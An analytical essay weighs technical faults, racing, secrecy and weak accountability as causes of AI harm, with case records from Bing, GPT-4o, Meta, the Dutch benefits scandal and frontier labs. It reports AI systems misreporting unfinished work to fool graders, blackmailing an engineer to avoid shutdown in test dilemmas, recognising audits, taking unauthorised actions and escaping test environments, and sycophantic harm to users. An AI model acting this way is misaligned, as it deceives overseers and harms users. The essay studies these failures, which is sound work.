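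### Training models to satisfy a grader

Developers also train language models on substitutes for the qualities they want. They reward answers that people or automated graders rate highly, but a high rating is only partial evidence that an answer is true or useful. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to flatter, a fault called *sycophancy*. The best-known case is the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

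The same gap appears when a model carries out long tasks and a grader checks the result. The model can score well by doing the work or by making unfinished work look complete. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the systems had done things they had not. Occasionally this worked even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating. These are a researcher's observations from using the systems, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often.

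Faults that researchers can measure are becoming much easier to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to ten faults that public tests can detect, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent worked on one fault. It proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on a single chip and tried to improve the test score without making the model less capable. The best methods significantly reduced the faults, including on a test the agents had not used and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, produced less effective methods.

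Chen and colleagues distinguish these faults from problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal. No objective test can show whether a fix for those problems has worked, and a person who judges the result may be wrong. The health-care developers had an advantage over anyone supervising a very capable AI, because once they knew that cost was a poor measure of need, they could count illnesses instead.

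### Narrow training with wide effects

Training that achieves its immediate purpose can also change other behaviour. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on narrow examples of bad conduct, such as insecure computer code, misbehaves on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to push the model's internal activity towards honesty as it answered. This more than restored its score on an honesty test, but even in the best result, 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned.

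It is still uncertain how common this is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models tended to show it more strongly. Models usually learned the intended task before the wider misbehaviour appeared, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

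Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This is compatible with the early-stopping result, because early stopping gives up some of the fit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the spread as still contested, and cites evidence that the measured amount of misbehaviour changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

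A company could therefore avoid some of this misbehaviour by testing its model at several points during training. Competition might discourage it from taking the time to do so, but the model's tendency to generalise badly comes from the training, not from competition.

### Teaching good conduct

When developers train a model to behave well, by contrast, the good behaviour may not extend to enough situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and can blackmail him over an affair. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

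Kutasov and colleagues concluded that earlier safety training had left a gap. Nearly all of it consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools, whereas the dilemmas placed it in charge of tools such as an email account. They compared several ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, which initially misbehaved in 22% of tests:

- Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, with responses that avoided the bad action, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%.
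- Using responses that also reasoned about ethics reduced it to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.
- Training the model to advise users on *their* ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest of these datasets, with only 3 million tokens (word fragments) of training text instead of about 85 million.

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A model trained on advice did better in the wider audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

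The percentages do not show how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted in Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". The comparison between training methods is more useful because it shows that a developer can nearly eliminate a fault from a test while leaving much of it in the model.

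Good results from one company may also fail to carry over to another. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Any effect on tests that resembled the documents tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of training on documents lasted through later training. They acknowledge that details specific to Anthropic may matter, and call the alignment of superintelligent AI "still an unsolved problem".

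Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success with advice on dilemmas is evidence that training can generalise, but developers cannot yet rely on it to do so.

Verification is hard partly because models may recognise a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model had realised when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says Lindsey's team then altered the model's internal activity during the audit to counteract this awareness. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports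 that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Better tools might eventually make verification easier. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most of the individual units in very large models, and that they misread earlier evidence as showing that the units were hopelessly tangled. Understanding the units would help, but a developer would still need to work out from them what the whole model will do in a new situation.

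### A developer with no rivals

A developer might have no competitors, publish its test results, let auditors in and have to pay for any damage it caused. It would then have strong incentives to find out whether its system was safe and to fix any problems. It could still fail if it chose a bad measure, trained a model that generalised badly or misread the results of a test that the model had recognised as a test.

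This matters most for systems that people cannot reliably supervise. Evan Hubinger considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). *Returning to ARC* adds that even people who are optimistic about present methods for preventing malicious behaviour typically expect them to fail once humans cannot recognise such behaviour even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and many methods might fail at about the same time. A developer with no competitors could reach that point too, though perhaps later.

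Every existing AI company has rivals, so the argument that technical failures would arise without competition has no direct test. Emergent misalignment supports the argument because it occurs in experiments with no product to release. However, the models in those experiments came from competing companies, so the experiments cannot show what a developer without rivals would have built from the start.

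One reply is that competition determines how much time developers spend on these problems, and whether an unsolved problem stops a release. The lone developer could spend another year looking for a better measure or a more revealing test. A company with close rivals might test less, or release a system despite a warning. Gan's model of AI races also relies on delay having this benefit.

A simple calculation shows how the two causes combine. Let f be the chance that training leaves a serious fault, m the chance that testing misses it, and r the chance that the company releases the system even after finding it. The chance of releasing a faulty system is then

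f × (m + (1 − m) × r).

Suppose that training leaves a fault in 20% of systems, and that a lone developer misses 30% of faults but never releases a system with a known one. Its chance of releasing a faulty system is 6%. If a racing company tests less, so that it misses 60% of faults, and releases a quarter of the systems in which it finds one, its chance is 14%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how racing amplifies the technical cause. Racing more than doubles the chance of releasing a faulty system here, but it would add nothing to this kind of harm if training never left a fault. If better methods cut the share of systems with faults to 2%, the two chances would fall to 0.6% and 1.4%.

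How much racing increases the danger depends on whether more care would reveal the fault. If testing missed 95% of faults however long it took, the lone developer's chance of releasing a faulty system would be 19%, and the racing company's would be barely higher. Slowing down would then help mainly by giving researchers time to invent better methods, rather than to run more of the same tests. That time is less useful if the problem needs insight nobody is close to having, and possibly more useful now that AI agents can do some of the research.

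Real failures can have both causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) discussed incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The company blamed weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Either better security or better models might have prevented the unauthorised actions.

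Grey and Segerie similarly class race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", separate from misalignment. Racing can still be a major cause, because when two causes multiply each other, as the commercial contest and the hazard externality do in Gan's model, neither has a fixed share of the harm. The technical cause is more fundamental only in that this kind of harm can occur without a race but not without a technical failure.

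### Deliberate misuse

A perfectly aligned system could still do harm if its user wanted it to. Fraudsters, propagandists and terrorists would exist even if AI companies did not compete, and a model that follows instructions more reliably may be more useful to them. Misuse is therefore another root cause of AI harm, and solving the specification problem would not remove it.

An attacker needs a harmful aim, access to a sufficiently capable model, a way around its safeguards, and whatever the model cannot supply. For example, a fraudster needs a victim who believes the message, and someone making a biological weapon needs materials and equipment. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes other bottlenecks, so one motivated person might accomplish what used to take a team of experts and substantial resources.

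Present and catastrophic misuse of AI have partly different causes. Few people who want to steal money also want to start a pandemic, so measures that discourage fraud may have no effect on people who want mass death. But weak safeguards could help both groups. Competition may lead a company to release a model before it has tested its safeguards, and secrecy may prevent outsiders from discovering that they are weak.

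Publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves, can help or harm. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, look inside it and train it further, which helps outsiders scrutinize it. Open weights allowed *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* to test models at successive stages of training, and the paper urges companies that offer training only through their own services to give customers similar access.

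The same freedom helps attackers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes earlier findings that small amounts of further training, sometimes on harmless material, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that runs the model itself can reject a training request, as OpenAI did with the election task in *Moloch's Bargain*. Once the weights are public, nobody can block such training or recall the copies.

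A company can be less opaque without making its model's weights public. It can publish test results and failures, or give auditors access to the model, without giving everyone the means to retrain it. Obermeyer and colleagues found and helped to correct the health-care algorithm's bias using access that the general public did not have. But someone has to grant such access, and outsiders have to trust the people who receive it. Race models that favour openness leave out misuse, so they cannot be used to decide how much to release.

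Technical work might reduce the conflict between allowing scrutiny and preventing misuse. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that confines a language model's *dual-use* knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, to separate modules that developers can switch on or off. If developers could leave the dangerous modules out of a public release, researchers could examine the rest of the model while attackers would have to find the missing knowledge elsewhere. The protection would fail if attackers could easily train the knowledge back in.

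## Case records of harm from AI already in use

A technical fault harms people only once someone puts the faulty system into use. Lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries have exposed how some of those decisions came about, which allows the same four questions about each case:

- Is there documentary evidence of competitive pressure?
- What did the organisation withhold, and from whom?
- Who had to answer for the harm?
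- Would it probably have happened anyway?

The records differ in strength as evidence. A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, which no court has yet tested. A company's statement is most credible where it admits a fault. An official finding comes from a court, regulator or public inquiry that has investigated for itself.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023, a day after Google announced a rival called Bard. Within days the chatbot had insulted and threatened users and urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Brauner and Chan write that Microsoft rushed the release, but cite no evidence that it shortened testing.

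At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that a race was starting and that the company would move fast. His statement shows the company's attitude, but not that it skipped any precaution. Better evidence of that came in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for review by a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

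The trials could have served as a warning. In November 2022 a user had complained on a public Microsoft support forum about a rude Bing chatbot, but few people outside the company could have known what the complaint referred to. Microsoft did not confirm until March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

Embarrassment led Microsoft to limit conversations with the chatbot to five exchanges ten days after the launch, though no court or regulator had made the company answer for the chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft had already explained that long sessions could confuse the model. Trout's argument about customer harm fits this case well, since users could see the fault and compare the product with others. Reporters and users found the problem so quickly that a longer private trial would probably have revealed it, so hurry is a plausible cause. The harm was mild compared with what followed at other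 companies.

### The launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI released its model GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That September Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork. He later confided in it about suicide and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son, discouraged him from letting his family find out and offered to draft a suicide note.

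The Raines blame a race with Google. They allege that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May, moved OpenAI's launch to the day before, and personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They also allege, citing "reports", that OpenAI then compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week.

Others have repeated the allegation. TIME quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as saying that OpenAI tested for a week instead of months because it wanted to beat Google. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a separate private suit, also refers to a single week. But the repetition adds little independent support, because both complaints quote the same unnamed employee, who said that colleagues had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The remark comes from a July 2024 Washington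 Post report, in which OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful but denied cutting corners on safety.

The Raines describe the team that called its work "squeezed" as the one that evaluates catastrophic risks before each release, so the shortened tests were not mainly about suicide. Other former employees they quote, such as Jan Leike, had worked on preventing AI systems from causing catastrophic harm to humanity. If the allegations are true, competition with Google weakened a safeguard against catastrophe, although no catastrophe followed. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o a medium risk, and its policy allowed the release of models at that level.

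The deadline is harder to connect to Adam Raine's death. His parents point to a different weakness in the testing, which they inferred from a document that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had apparently tested GPT-4o with one harmful request at a time. On that test, the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations of several turns. More testing with single requests would not have revealed this problem. OpenAI needed a different test, much as the developers of the biased health-care algorithm needed a different measure of need. With more time, someone might have thought of it, but this is a guess.

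The family also criticises OpenAI's choices outside launch week. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that encouraged self-harm. Five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the assistant was to let people feel heard, encourage them to seek support and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instead instructed the model to take extra care with the subject. The Raines see these changes as an effort to keep users talking, but the wording they quote is also consistent with a belief that refusing to talk leaves a suicidal person more alone.

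His parents' complaint also says that OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never stopped a conversation. OpenAI had eleven months between the launch and his death to change how it responded to such flags. The launch deadline cannot explain why it didn't, though continuing competition for users might.

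On the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. The Raines argue that it had been hiding a known flaw. The admission shows that the flaw existed, but not who knew about it or when. Outsiders could not easily have discovered the flaw, because OpenAI had published the perfect scores but not the lower ones. The Raines learned of their son's conversations only when they searched his devices after he died.

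OpenAI denied in its November 2025 reply to the suit that it had caused the death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine towards help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The complaint itself quotes a message in which he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He was therefore at risk before he used ChatGPT, but that does not mean he would have died without it.

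### The flattering update of 2025

In April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The Innovation Attorney, in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, summarises the company's explanation that a reward based on users' approval had weakened the main controls on accuracy. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days. In February 2026 it retired several versions of GPT-4o, citing the same problem.

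OpenAI gave more detail in May 2025. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the update, so the company released it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It had a warning before the release but gave more weight to users' approval. OpenAI did not mention a rival or a deadline in its account.

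This episode resembles the experiments in which models trained to win approval became less honest even though there was no competitor. Close rivals might increase the temptation to favour approval, but the record contains no direct evidence that they did so here.

ChatGPT continued to flatter users after OpenAI withdrew the update. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes how ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. Their conversations took place in May 2025, after the withdrawal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

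### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint covers harm to customers, such as suicides, delusions, false tax advice and a fatal drug combination that ChatGPT allegedly called safe. It also covers harm to outsiders, alleging that ChatGPT helped a student prepare a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people and injured six.

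Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that OpenAI had put "the AI race" before children's safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The complaint also attributes the harms to a quest "to win the AI arms race". However, it says that OpenAI profits from longer conversations because they supply training data, sell subscriptions and raise the company's market value, all of which a company without rivals would also want.

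The complaint is more specific about secrecy. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as able to help run a farm or manage a person's health without disclosing that it makes mistakes. Uthmeier's office also alleges in a news release (2026) that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Florida also complains that the free version does not check users' ages, and that the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 work only if a family chooses to link its accounts.

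In the same month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026).

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that OpenAI continued its releases without enough safety testing, even though whistleblowers had made the dangers plain. They also allege that it failed to keep a pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

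These suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one set of allegations that eight states consider worth pursuing. All of the states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), though the 42-state investigation had much broader support.

Arkansas's lawsuit against OpenAI links present harms to catastrophic risk more directly than the other cases here. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint covers both injuries linked to chatbots and OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environments. Arkansas seeks $10,000 for each violation, and another $10,000 where the victim was elderly or disabled. It also asks the court to stop tests of the most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, and to ban self-improving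 models until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Iowa brings a separate claim over testing autonomous agents.

Arkansas relies on a law against deceptive trade practices and another on children's privacy, so one lawsuit can address both kinds of harm if a company misled people about both. Each harm would still need a different order, because a fine for bad medical advice would not contain an escaped agent, and halting advanced tests would not help a teenager using a model that is already public. The case is better evidence that the two harms share a route to accountability than that one measure would reduce both.

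OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. An average can hide the few heavy users whom the lawsuits concern. Adam Raine was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025, according to his parents.

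OpenAI also asked for policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Similarly, when Meta settled the states' claims over social media in August 2026, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt the same child-safety measures. A company that must pay for precautions has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too. These requests are therefore indirect evidence that competition makes precautions costly, although they also suit a defendant that wants to share the blame.

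### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic conversations with children. According to Reuters, legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, said the passages allowing such conversations were mistaken, and removed them.

Forty-four state attorneys general then wrote to Meta and 11 other AI companies, warning that the rules allowed such role-play with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's summary, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

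People at Meta wrote and approved these rules, and a chatbot that followed them perfectly would still have behaved badly. Brauner and Chan's first root cause, the difficulty of making AI do what its designers intend, therefore does not explain this case.

Some evidence suggests that fear of rivals shaped Meta's approach. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing employees, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits on the chatbots, saying he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. Zuckerberg's reported worry about losing users to competitors fits the definition of race dynamics, but the remark comes from unnamed witnesses and contains no mention of the rules on children.

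Parents and regulators could not object to the rules before the leak because they did not know about them. Meta removed the passages after Reuters sent it questions but before Reuters published its report. This is the clearest case here of secrecy keeping a harmful practice going, since the prospect of publicity was enough to make Meta withdraw the written permission.

Courts have also begun to hear claims against smaller companies. In 2024, the family of another teenager who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The ruling did not establish that the company caused the death, but the opposite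 ruling could have blocked many such suits before anyone examined the evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim part of their childcare costs from the tax administration, which pays them in advance. Over more than a decade, the administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them. Official inquiries found that its risk-profiling software, which Brauner and Chan blame, was one part of a larger failure.

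From 2013 to 2019 a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also chose parents for investigation without the model. If they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped payments to everyone who used it.

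The financial ruin came largely from the law and how officials interpreted it. A parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the entire year's benefit, which might be tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they classified as deliberately or grossly at fault.

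*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the harm and had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Politicians had demanded a crackdown in 2013 after the discovery that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to obtain Dutch benefits. The government expected to fund the extra anti-fraud work with the money it recovered, which gave officials a reason to demand repayments whether or not they were justified.

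Secrecy then prolonged the harm. Parents often could not learn what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. In a 2017 memo, a legal adviser inside the tax administration warned that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Parliament did not see the memo until 2020. Many of the parents had low incomes or a migrant background, and few could afford a long legal fight against the state. When parents did appeal, the court agreed with the tax administration about the law.

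Accountability came late but went further than in any of the company cases. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered each wronged family at least €30,000. The Data Protection Authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case, because the state has immunity from prosecution for such acts.

Much of the harm would probably have happened without the risk model. Officials could have selected parents by hand, as they did in the investigations of childcare agencies, and the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined them. The model influenced which parents came under suspicion, and its use of nationality directed more suspicion towards foreigners.

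### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home near Detroit, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours over watches stolen from a shop in 2018. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from the shop's security camera to his old driving licence photo.

The facial recognition match came with a warning that it was only a lead, not sufficient reason for an arrest. A detective then had a security contractor look at six photographs, including one of Williams. The contractor, who had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the video, picked out Williams. This identification looked like separate evidence but depended on the match, because software that searches for similar faces will tend to return someone whom a person would also mistake for the thief.

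Williams says he learned of the software's role when an officer remarked during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong. He alleged in a lawsuit that the detective's warrant request did not disclose that the image was poor or that the witness had not been at the shop. In 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows a facial recognition match. The settlement was not a finding of fault, but the new rules address the errors Williams described.

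Racial bias in the software may have contributed to the misidentification. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial recognition algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. That finding does not prove race caused this error, because the image was so poor that the software might have misidentified anyone.

No record shows that the police were competing with anybody. DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software, told the New York Times in 2020 that it did not formally measure the system's accuracy or bias. Competition between suppliers might discourage such tests, but so might customers who never ask for them. Better police work, such as checking where Williams was at the time of the theft, would have prevented the arrest even with the same software.

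### The answers compared

| Case | Competitive pressure | Withheld, and from whom | Who had to answer | Would it probably have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 2023 | Public statements by Microsoft's chief executive | The model's identity and early trials, from the public | Microsoft, to users and the press only | Less likely with a longer trial |
| GPT-4o launch and the Raine suit | Alleged: launch moved to beat Google | Weakness in long conversations, from users and parents (whether knowingly is disputed) | OpenAI and Altman, in court | Unclear; the hurried tests mainly concerned catastrophic risk |
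| Flattering update, 2025 | None in OpenAI's account | Testers' doubts, from users until after the withdrawal | OpenAI, to users and later to state investigators | Plausibly, in any company that trained on approval |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Reported by unnamed employees; Meta denies resisting safeguards | The rules, from parents and regulators | Meta, to attorneys general and the public | Less likely if the rules had been public |
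| Dutch childcare benefits | None found | Reasons and files, from parents; a legal warning, from parliament | The government, which resigned, and the tax administration | Yes, for much of it, even without AI |
| Detroit arrest, 2020 | None found | The weakness of the evidence, allegedly from the court | The city, through a settlement | Not with proper police work |

The table leaves out the suits by Florida and the eight other states because they concern many incidents, and the answers might differ for each one. The suits show that accountability for chatbot harms had grown by late 2026. Stan reports that in September Florida asked a court to halt development of ChatGPT while its case continues. OpenAI faced no comparable demand when it released GPT-4o.

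### Whether efficiency is the same cause as racing

Brauner and Chan group the Dutch tax administration's pursuit of efficiency with Bing's hurried release as examples of competitive pressure and limited accountability. A company in a hurry and an office short of money can both save time or money by being less careful, and in both cases other people may be harmed.

Competition and the pursuit of efficiency respond to different remedies. If every AI company had agreed to slow down, Microsoft would have had less reason to release its chatbot in February 2023. The Dutch tax administration had no rival threatening to overtake it and would still have wanted to recover money cheaply. Its model was fairly simple and did not depend on competition between AI companies. The pursuit of efficiency is therefore a separate cause, and it also produces harm without AI, as it did in the investigations of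 childcare agencies.

Efficiency is better understood as a motive that becomes dangerous when accountability is weak than as a form of race. The tax administration could save money by refusing to hear parents out only because, for years, no court required it to hear them. If "race" also covered politicians who compete to look tough on fraud, or police forces that want to solve more cases, almost every organisation would be in one, and the claim that races cause harm would mean little.

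This supports half of Brauner and Chan's heading. Limited accountability links the Dutch case to the chatbot cases, while competition does not.

### Which driver recurs most

Opacity appears in all six cases. Competitive pressure appears in three, and Bing's is the only one where the evidence comes from the company's own public statements. Accountability was weak when the Dutch, Detroit, Meta and GPT-4o harms occurred. In the other two cases, Bing and the flattering update, users noticed the fault and the companies acted within days.

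However, the count overstates the importance of secrecy. Every organisation withholds some information, so an investigator who looks for secrecy will nearly always find it. Secrecy also did not start most of these harms. Bing would have insulted its users even if they had known which model they were using. Secrecy mattered most in the Dutch case, where it delayed help for years, and at Meta, where it protected a rule that the company dropped once reporters asked about it.

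Secrecy also combined with weak accountability in both cases. Dutch parents could not challenge reasons they had never seen, and Williams could not contest a warrant before his arrest. Courts were available but lacked either the information or the willingness to use it. More disclosure would have helped Williams if it had reached the judge who approved the warrant. It would have helped the Dutch parents less while the Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing rule.

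### The missing comparison group

These six cases were noticed because something went wrong. If a company rushes to release a chatbot and it hurts no one, nobody opens an inquiry, so the records leave out every case in which racing or secrecy did no harm.

Suppose AI companies launch 100 products, 80 of them under pressure from rivals, and one launch in ten causes serious harm whether or not there was pressure. Ten launches would then cause harm, eight of them made under pressure. Someone who read only those ten case files would find pressure from rivals in most of them, even though it had no effect on the rate of harm. To detect an effect, they would also need to know how many of the other 90 launches were made under pressure.

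Some cases are also more likely to be recorded than others. A widely used product generates more complaints even if it is no more dangerous than others, and Levy reports the states' estimate that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market. Lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. Harms that leave a written record, such as a chat log or a repayment demand, are easier to document than a program's unannounced rejection of a job application. Cases that were kept completely secret are missing, so case records may understate the harm that secrecy does while exaggerating how distinctive it is.

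A fair comparison would need a list of AI launches chosen regardless of outcome, showing how long the company tested each system, how much pressure it faced from rivals and any harm that followed. Only the companies hold much of that information, and they rarely publish it.

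## Case records from frontier AI development

*Frontier AI* companies build the most capable models of the day, and they take some precautions against catastrophe. They test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, guard its weights against theft, and publish rules for when they would hold a model back. Case records can show whether racing, secrecy or weak accountability has weakened these precautions. Because no AI catastrophe has happened, the records cannot show whether any of the three would cause one. Evidence of weakened precautions is a more modest finding, since a precaution can be weakened without a catastrophe following.

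### Shorter tests and late reports

Later reporting suggests that the hurried tests before GPT-4o's launch, which mainly concerned catastrophic risk, were not an isolated lapse. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company now gave staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

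Both accounts could be true, because a test that once took a person a week can take a computer an hour. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for. If GPT-4's testers needed two months to discover some of its abilities, a one-week trial of a more capable model could miss similarly unexpected ones.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not release the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise of openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said that it had tested the model before release. If so, the failure was secrecy rather than haste, because people were using the model before outsiders had any results to check.

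### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Frontier companies publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Several have made those safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warns in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

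The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use a rival's unprotected model. Suppose two companies have models that could help terrorists, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% while both have strong safeguards. If one company drops its safeguards, the chance rises to 5%. If the second follows, the chance rises only to 5.5%, because attackers already had a model to use. The second company can truthfully say it added only half a percentage point. But now neither company can lower the chance by more than half a point by restoring its safeguards alone, although together they could bring it back to 1%.

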